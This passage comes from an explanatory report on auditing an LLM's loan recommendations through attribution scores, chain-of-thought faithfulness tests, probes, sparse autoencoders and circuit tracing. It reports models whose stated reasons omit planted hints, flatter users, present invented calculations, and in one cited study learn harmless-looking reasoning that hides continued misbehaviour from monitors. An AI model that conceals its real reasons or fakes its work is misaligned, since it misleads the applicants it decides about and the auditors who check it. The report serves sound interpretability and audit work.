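Scoring three facts took eight versions of the application, and each additional unit doubles that number. Five units are still manageable. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which scores the risk sections of company reports, notes that an average report has five risk headings and so needs 32 evaluations. An application of 2,000 tokens has 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰², so nobody can calculate exact values for its tokens this way.

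The usual way out is to sample. KernelSHAP runs the model on some of the subsets and fits the values φ that best satisfy

$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that the method concentrates on very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single unit is easiest to see. It would return the exact Shapley values if it were fitted to every subset with the right weights, but a sample gives only estimates. Even these estimates require many model runs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives affected answers to 285 questions. With 200 sampled subsets per question, this took 57,000 runs for each model.

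Randomness in the model's answers causes a further error. Naudot and colleagues show that if the auditor runs the model twice on the same subset and gets different answers, the values may no longer add up to the total change. Storing the first answer and reusing it makes them add up again, but it treats one random draw as the model's fixed response. Averaging many draws before storing the result seems safer.

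LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also alters the input at random and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the words present. The fit counts versions close to the original most heavily, on the assumption that the model behaves almost like a weighted sum near it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output and that LIME can credit absent words.

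Gradient methods need white-box access but far fewer runs. A gradient measures how much the score for "Refuse" would change if one entry in a token's vector changed very slightly. This can miss a decisive fact. If the model refuses nearly everyone with a ratio above 40 percent, then at 60 percent a small change makes no difference and the gradient is close to zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an input made of filler tokens, moving to the real input in small steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

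$$\phi_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_i} f\left(E' + \frac{k}{m}(E - E')\right)$$

Here e_i is the vector of token i, e_i′ is the filler's vector, E and E′ contain all the vectors of the real input and the filler input, f is the score for the answer, and m is the number of steps. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses ten steps. The method assumes that the filler is a fair stand-in for "nothing" and that the model behaves sensibly along the path, although a point halfway between the filler and "payments" doesn't correspond to any word.

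Getting attention weights takes no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. Treating them as importance scores assumes that later layers use what each token passes on in proportion to its weight, which seems to be false. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts that each contained a passage and a yes-or-no question. Attention weights explained a median of 0.2 percent of the variation in the effects of these deletions, and never more than about 6 percent. Many comparisons matched one model's attention with another model's deletion effects, which will have lowered the median. But one model's deletion effects explained a median of 45 percent of the variation in another's, so differences between models can't be the main reason attention explained so little.

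### What the scores can hide

When facts are related, we can learn little about the model from how they share credit. Suppose an application lists missed payments and a low credit score that results from them. Either one alone lowers the probability of approval from 0.50 to 0.40, and both together also lower it to 0.40. Leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, because the other remains when one is removed. Shapley gives each −0.05, but would give −0.10 to the pair if the auditor treated them as one unit. The Shapley values would be the same even if the model used only the credit score when it had both, because the probabilities would be the same.

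Removing text also produces inputs unlike real ones. Seven of the eight applications in the worked example are incomplete, and a bank would rarely see a file that lists missed payments and nothing else. A low approval probability for such a file may be due to the missing information. Replacing facts with realistic alternatives reduces this problem, but then the scores depend on which alternatives the auditor considers realistic.

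If the model writes a page of assessment, there is no single number to explain, so researchers have to choose how to measure changes in the text. Shilpika and colleagues use the probability of the exact response, so a refusal in different words counts as a change. Naudot and colleagues convert the new and original texts into vectors that represent their meaning, then compare the vectors. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also checks whether one text logically follows from the other. It found that the choice of measure affects which attribution method looks best. Methods that favour sentences sharing words with the output did better when the test compared vectors.

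Later sentences in a long answer also depend on earlier ones. A recommendation may follow from a remark about risk three paragraphs earlier, and that remark may follow from the missed payments. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through this intermediate text. The paper tested its method by deleting prompt sentences in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In two sets of 40 comparisons, the method always beat scores that ignored the intermediate text, by an average of 11 percent in one set and 16 percent in the other.

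### How well the methods do in tests

Most tests of faithfulness use the same kind of deletion. Removing the highest-scoring words should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should change it little (sufficiency). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in a common version of these tests. On film reviews, random scores beat all six established methods at sufficiency. The random scores kept 80 words on average, while the established methods kept between 8 and 21, so the test favored methods that kept more of the review.

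Huang and Chan then made every method keep the same share of words, and compared eight methods with random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B across five datasets. On average, all eight beat random scores on sufficiency, but most had an advantage only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the methods rank the top words badly or because the models need the surrounding text. Either way, the result is poor support for an explanation that names two or three words. The results on comprehensiveness were much weaker. In one model, random scores averaged 0.499 and the eight methods ranged from 0.490 to 0.520; in the other, three of the eight did worse than random.

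Sun and colleagues tested attribution scores on answers whose source they knew. They gave five open models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that placed the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answered "Ankara" must have used the passage. The researchers then checked whether the scores could be used to tell if an answer came from the passage or from memory. Overwriting one token at a time typically removed about 20 percent of the uncertainty about the source. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9 percent, although both had scored well on the usual faithfulness tests.

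Integrated gradients was better at locating the answer within the passage, often ranking it among the top few tokens. All the methods tended to do worse on long passages. When there were two passages, integrated gradients and overwriting tended to score the later one higher, and attention the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used. An auditor with a long loan file should therefore reorder it and check whether the scores change.

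These results also show the danger of judging attributions by eye. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) preferred integrated gradients to attention and to SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, partly because integrated gradients highlighted words like "wonderful" in positive reviews. Those highlights make the explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful.

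Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right, either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and then altered the features to measure their real effects. SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but at no more than 0.28 with the size of the effects, and they failed to predict the direction. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the methods were explaining a small classifier trained on the features, while the effects came from GPT-2 itself. More importantly, the scores identified the affected features well when the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance when they deleted the key word (0.52). Attribution may therefore not reveal that a bank's model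 refused an applicant because her file didn't mention any savings.

An auditor who can't get probabilities from the bank's supplier might run attribution on an open model that makes similar recommendations. Chlenski and colleagues tested this on eleven models. One model's answers explained a median of 72 percent of the variation in another's, but much of that agreement came from models getting the same questions right. The effects of deleting text matched less well. One model's effects explained only 45 percent of the variation in another's for sentences and 17 percent for single words. The substitution worked best when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In those cases, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the rest.

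### When to use attribution

Attribution is still the right choice when the input divides into a handful of meaningful facts, the output is a definite decision, and the auditor can run the same version of the model as often as she needs. Ten facts can be included or left out in 1,024 combinations, which is few enough to test for a disputed case if the supplier returns probabilities. The scores show how the recommendation depends on the facts, including facts that the model's stated reasons leave out. They don't show how the model computed the recommendation, or whether a high-scoring fact is a lawful reason for refusing credit.

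For longer inputs, the scores are most useful for suggesting what to test. Shilpika and colleagues asked a small Llama model when NASA launched the Cassini probe, and it gave the right year but added a muddled remark about grammar. The scores pointed to part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text. When they changed the word to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. In the loan case, a large negative score for the place of worship would be a reason to change only that line in many applications and compare the decisions.

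## Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation for a recommendation is to ask the model for its reasons. The loan officer did this when requesting the recommendation, and the model's reply is the only explanation most users will see. Asking uses a few more tokens, requires no special access and produces an answer in plain language.

A model can give its reasons after its answer, as in the sentence that followed "Refuse", or before it, in a chain of thought. The model computes its answer from text that includes the chain of thought, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it is not guaranteed to. The model may already be likely to refuse before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may only justify the refusal.

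### Planting a hint

Nobody has a list of the true causes to compare with the stated reasons, so researchers create a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours (C). If the model switches to (C), the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The score is

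$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

For the bank's model, the hint could be a note that the branch manager expects a refusal.

Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer the model gave.

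Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two that did, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

Newer results show higher acknowledgement rates, but they vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with similar hints, and they switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint mattered more than the number of parameters a model used per token, which explained only 7 percent of the variation.

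| What the hint told the model | Acknowledgement rate |
| --- | --- |
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged blatantly improper hints more often than they acknowledged ordinary social pressure. If the same is true at the bank, the model's reasoning is less likely to mention the manager's opinion than it would be to mention a stolen file.

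These percentages depend partly on how faithfulness is measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly double its score in the 2025 study. The difference may reflect Young's more explicit hints, a possible update to the model by its supplier, or the different ways the two studies judged acknowledgement. When Young rescored the same responses with a method that accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, the average rose to 82.6 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. A supplier who quotes a single faithfulness score should therefore explain what counted as an acknowledgement.

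Users may also see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An applicant shown only the answer may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

In real use, the influence may also come from an attached document. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models a question that people disagree about, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked up the user's emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material that the model had to infer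 the view from. For answers that matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came through the tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Raw material also lowered the rate in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably raise it. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap. Some answers may have matched the user's view by chance, leaving no decision to report, but such matches would be about as common with either route. A bank that attaches emails or a customer profile to each application should test its model with hints placed in that material.

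### Tampering with the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes that the reasoning leaves out. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, they cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the corrupted step, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on a broad knowledge test and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

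Because the mathematics questions had received a different kind of corruption, Jia and Mu also compared the effect of altered numbers on both tasks. These led to wrong answers 64.5 percent of the time on hard arithmetic, 16 times the rate on school mathematics. The written steps seem to matter more to the answer when the task is hard for the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes another study that found the same for problems requiring more computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites related work in which models kept writing "performative" reasoning long after they had reached an answer.

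Jia and Mu's results may have another explanation. Within the knowledge test, the rate was highest, at 53.7 percent, for questions about global facts, which mostly require recall. A model that doesn't know a fact may go along with a confident false statement in its own text, while a model that ignores a corrupted step may have checked its work. In a small model trained specifically to reason, errors spread less often across all the tasks.

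If the pattern holds for loans, the model's written reasoning is least informative in routine cases. A model can probably identify a hopeless application without working through it, and would then write much the same paragraph whatever had caused the decision. The decision on a borderline application that requires several calculations is more likely to depend on the written steps.

### Predicting the next decision

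An explanation should also help a reader predict the model's decision in a similar case. If the model's stated reason for refusing an application is a high debt-to-income ratio, we would expect a different result for a similar applicant with a ratio of 20 percent.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. A model classifies a case, for example whether a patient has heart disease or whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explains its answer. A second model sees the case and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about a real case that differs in at most two details. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

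$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30 percent.

The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

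They also found that between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It kept the car on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. In the income task, however, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age.

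In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result with ordinary chatbot conversations. They looked for surprising responses, changed the prompts to find their causes, and tested whether a model's own explanation helped other models predict the effect of such changes. The explanations didn't help for either of the two models they tested. In a separate example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the title to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 runs.

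Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain yes-or-no decisions about short, structured profiles, while Karvonen and colleagues asked them to explain odd behaviour in open-ended text, which the researchers had deliberately collected. A loan recommendation is closer to the yes-or-no decisions, which is encouraging, but an auditor is often looking for odd behaviour, such as a dependence that no one anticipated.

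It is also unclear how much of an explanation's value comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so the other model's explanation was roughly nine-tenths as useful. They take the remaining difference as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of changing a prompt, and found that a model was no better at predicting its own behaviour than another model trained on the same data. A reader may therefore learn little from a model's stated reason that a competent observer would not have guessed.

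### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output without further checks. In their view, a faithful explanation must contain steps that the answer depends on and disclose every critical cause.

Besides the hint experiments, Barez and colleagues cite cases where researchers compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining a rough estimate of the total with memorised sums, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues suspect such mismatches arise because a model does many things in parallel, while a written explanation has to present one sequence of steps.

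They also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 217 relied on it as a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, which people also checked, 14 out of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that much of this evidence confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. Any readable explanation leaves things out, and a hint may be one of them. They first reproduced the pattern in three small models, where at least 80 percent of the answers that switched came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests to those cases.

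One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one combination of model and hint, so the reasoning had affected those answers. Another test trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be applied.

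Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, and let x_h and c_h be the same with the hint added. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

We can apply this to the loan with invented numbers. Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.30 with the original application and the original reasoning. Adding the manager's note but keeping that reasoning raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.10. Removing the note but using the reasoning the model wrote after reading it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.25. The note worked mainly by making the model write more harshly about the missed payments, and that harsher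 text helped cause the refusal.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that such reasoning does influence the answer. But it doesn't help the applicant much, because she would still read about her missed payments and never learn of the note.

The models also answered each question 128 times, to test whether they would mention the hint if given more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50 percent for the other two small models. For hints hidden in tags or in visual marks, extra attempts made almost no difference. Some omissions therefore happen by chance, while others seem to be systematic.

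Zaman and Srivastava's reply also has a weakness, because the model they used to detect mentions of a hint found only 31 percent of the real ones, and only 36 percent of the mentions it flagged were real. But when they repeated two of the tests on reasoning that contained no hint-related words, their conclusions held.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful without recording every computation, and they recommend continuing to use it for monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. Their results show that stated reasons often contribute to an answer, but not that those reasons are complete, so an audit for bias that relies on them could miss the reason that matters.

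### Training models to give their real reasons

Developers usually reward a model for correct final answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that this doesn't ensure that the model's reasoning affects its answer. Some researchers have therefore tried rewarding faithfulness directly.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a model answer questions with and without a hint. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make the hint's influence explicit, and the researchers trained it on the new version. On one dataset, a monitor that read the reasoning detected 12 percent of the hint's effects before training. After training, it detected 87 percent,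 with false alarms below 3 percent.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her. Its reasoning mentioned her opinion but gave other grounds for the answer and left out the opinion's influence. After training, its reasoning first concluded that the act was wrong, then stated that it would adjust the answer to fit her view. The model still agreed with her, so the training had made the flattery visible without removing it. *CRoS* (2026), which uses a different reward, reports similar examples.

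So far the improvement is narrow. Hase and Potts raised their main score by about 35 points on planted hints, but by only about 2 points when they changed the questions in more general ways. Hints that argued against an option also remained a problem, with the score rising only from 53 to 57 percent. That weakness matters for lending, because a lender's model would be given plenty of evidence against approval.

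Training can also lead a model to cite influences that didn't affect its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour, then asked it about answers it had given after a user stated an opinion. Its explanations cited the opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82 percent of those where it hadn't. Penalising bad reasoning during training can instead lead a model to hide real influences. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised in this way learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Similarly, if a bank penalised its model for mentioning religion, the model might stop mentioning it but still use it in decisions.

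### What an auditor may infer

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the stated reason is a debt-to-income ratio of 41 percent, she can submit the same application with a ratio of 30 percent and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the ratio wasn't decisive in this file, although it may still have contributed. She should ask the supplier for the full reasoning as well as the final answer, and run disputed cases several times, since one run may include something that the others omit.

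If the reasoning mentions the place of worship as a mark against the applicant, she has a serious lead. It isn't proof, because a model's stated reasons sometimes include factors that made no difference, but deleting the line and running the application again will usually show whether it affected the result.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the place of worship affected the decision, and that the reasoning never mentions it when it had no effect. If the model acknowledges real influences 70 percent of the time, reasoning that omits it lowers her suspicion to 7 percent:

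$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 0.07$$

At an acknowledgement rate of 25 percent, her suspicion falls only to 16 percent. Both rates come from planted hints, which are usually conspicuous, so the rate for a subtle prejudice could be far lower. Researchers call a factor an unverbalized bias when it systematically shifts decisions but doesn't appear in the stated reasons. She can find such a bias only by comparing decisions.

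## Reading the model's internal computation

An auditor with white-box access can record the model's activations while it processes the application and search them for signs of the place of worship, whether or not the model's stated reasons mention it. But each layer produces thousands of activations for every token, and because of superposition a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers have developed several ways to translate activations into concepts a person can understand.

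### Looking for a known concept

If the auditor knows what she is looking for, she can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. She collects applications that mention religious activity and others that don't, and records the activations h that each produces at one layer. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

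is close to 1 for applications that mention religion and close to 0 for the rest.

Probes can detect fairly abstract concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The probes correctly classified almost all of 3,850 test prompts from other sources. Some of these prompts contained harmful requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data, and others were harmless but looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

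A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. If the application mentions a place of worship, the activations will almost certainly reflect that, even if it has no effect on the recommendation. A probe is more informative when it detects an applicant's religion in a file that never states it, because the model must have inferred the religion from other details. The auditor would still have to find out whether it affects the decision.

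### Sparse autoencoders

Each probe looks for one concept that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the concepts without being told what they are. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the model under study. An encoder turns the activations h into a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the list:

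$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

averaged over a large collection of text. The squared distance is the reconstruction error, Ω(z) is a penalty on long lists (often the sum of the strengths), and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The two-number layer described earlier shows why the penalty is needed. It stored missed payments as (1, 0), a place of worship as (−0.5, 0.87) and self-employment as (−0.5, −0.87). When an application mentioned missed payments and a place of worship, the activations were (0.5, 0.87). A list with strengths of 1, 1 and 0, in that order, rebuilds them exactly, but so does one with strengths of 2, 2 and 1, which wrongly includes self-employment. The correct list gets the smaller penalty because its strengths add up to 2 rather than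 5.

In practice the penalty also makes the strengths too small, so many newer designs drop it and keep only the K strongest features for each token. The choice of K can greatly affect how many features the autoencoder recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A sparse autoencoder of this type recovered 98.4 percent of them when K was 20 and 23.4 percent when K was 50.

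Training produces directions without names, so researchers label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what the passages have in common. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a label based only on those passages is weak evidence. A better test is whether the label predicts which new passages will activate the feature and which will not, including near misses. For a "missed payments" feature, a near miss might be a passage about payments made on time.

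Researchers then test what a feature does by changing its strength and letting the model continue. If z′ is the altered list, the new activations are

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

In the two-number example, switching off the place-of-worship feature means subtracting (−0.5, 0.87) from (0.5, 0.87), which leaves (1, 0). The layer would contain the same values if the application mentioned only the missed payments. The formula changes h itself rather than replacing it with the decoder's reconstruction. If it used the reconstruction, the auditor couldn't tell whether the recommendation changed because of the feature or because the reconstruction was poor.

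Early successes with this method came from small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then publicly available from Anthropic. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. They found features for famous people and places, and for abstract ideas such as sarcasm and errors in computer code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Turning features up or down changed the model's output in ways that matched the labels the researchers had given them.

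An auditor using such a tool has too much to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. It describes an experiment that averages the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before extracting features. In one example, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But the averaged features were less precise. They identified the right turn among ten candidates 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for ordinary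 features.

### Are the features really in the model?

A sparse autoencoder always produces features, whether or not they correspond to anything the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations built from known features. They measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained, which is 100 percent for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. A good reconstruction score, which suppliers may quote, is therefore little evidence that the features match those the model uses.

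Readable labels are also weak evidence of what a model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which sparse autoencoders trained on models with random parameters got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models in several settings. A model with random parameters has learned nothing, so the scores must partly reflect patterns in the text.

Even a real concept may not have a feature of its own. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all of them. The concept was split across several narrower features, and larger sets of features made this worse. A narrow feature can also take over cases from a general one, so that the general feature covers only something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". An auditor who watches a "religion"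 feature could therefore miss an applicant who volunteers at a mosque, if a separate "mosque" feature covers those cases.

Switching features on and off can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines two parts. One part tracks a concept but has no connection to the output. The other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Pushing the activations along this direction changes the answer through a route that the model wasn't using before. An auditor could therefore make the bank's model refuse applicants by turning up "religion" and wrongly conclude that religion had been affecting its decisions. She could also block one route, see no change, and wrongly conclude that religion had no effect, when a second route had taken over. The test would be more trustworthy if she also changed random directions by the same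 amount for comparison, and used only feature strengths that occur in real files.

Smith and his colleagues had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. They reasoned that a classifier built from a few meaningful features should do better than an ordinary probe on prompts disguised in unfamiliar ways, because it would rely on fewer accidental patterns. A classifier using one feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. Further training of the sparse autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions left out relevant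 information.

After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong, simple method to compare them with.

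In these comparisons, the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, which are the conditions where probes work best. Sparse autoencoders seem more useful for noticing things nobody thought to look for. For instance, they helped the Google DeepMind team discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and that a classifier could exploit the difference. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem in other ways, given more time. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and using a sparse autoencoder when a reusable set of features would help with exploration.

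### Tracing the steps to one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. Researchers use circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, to try to map these steps for a single prompt.

The researchers first build a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention layers but swaps each block of neurons for a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input, so its features approximate the block's computation as well as its result. In Anthropic's version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later block, which shortens the chains of steps. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts.

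Half is too few to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement for each prompt. They copy the original's attention weights and add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's numbers. The output now matches exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

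$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the less influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour explained, and the researchers group related features by hand.

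*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, one path led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Another path led directly from Dallas to "Austin". To check that the original model worked this way, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

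The method can also expose a false explanation. In another test, the model had to calculate five times the cosine of 23,423, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, this number came from the suggested answer and the multiplication by 5 that was still to come, with no sign of a real calculation. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's written reasoning led to the new number. But they already suspected the hint, so their task was easier than an audit in which nobody knows what to look for.

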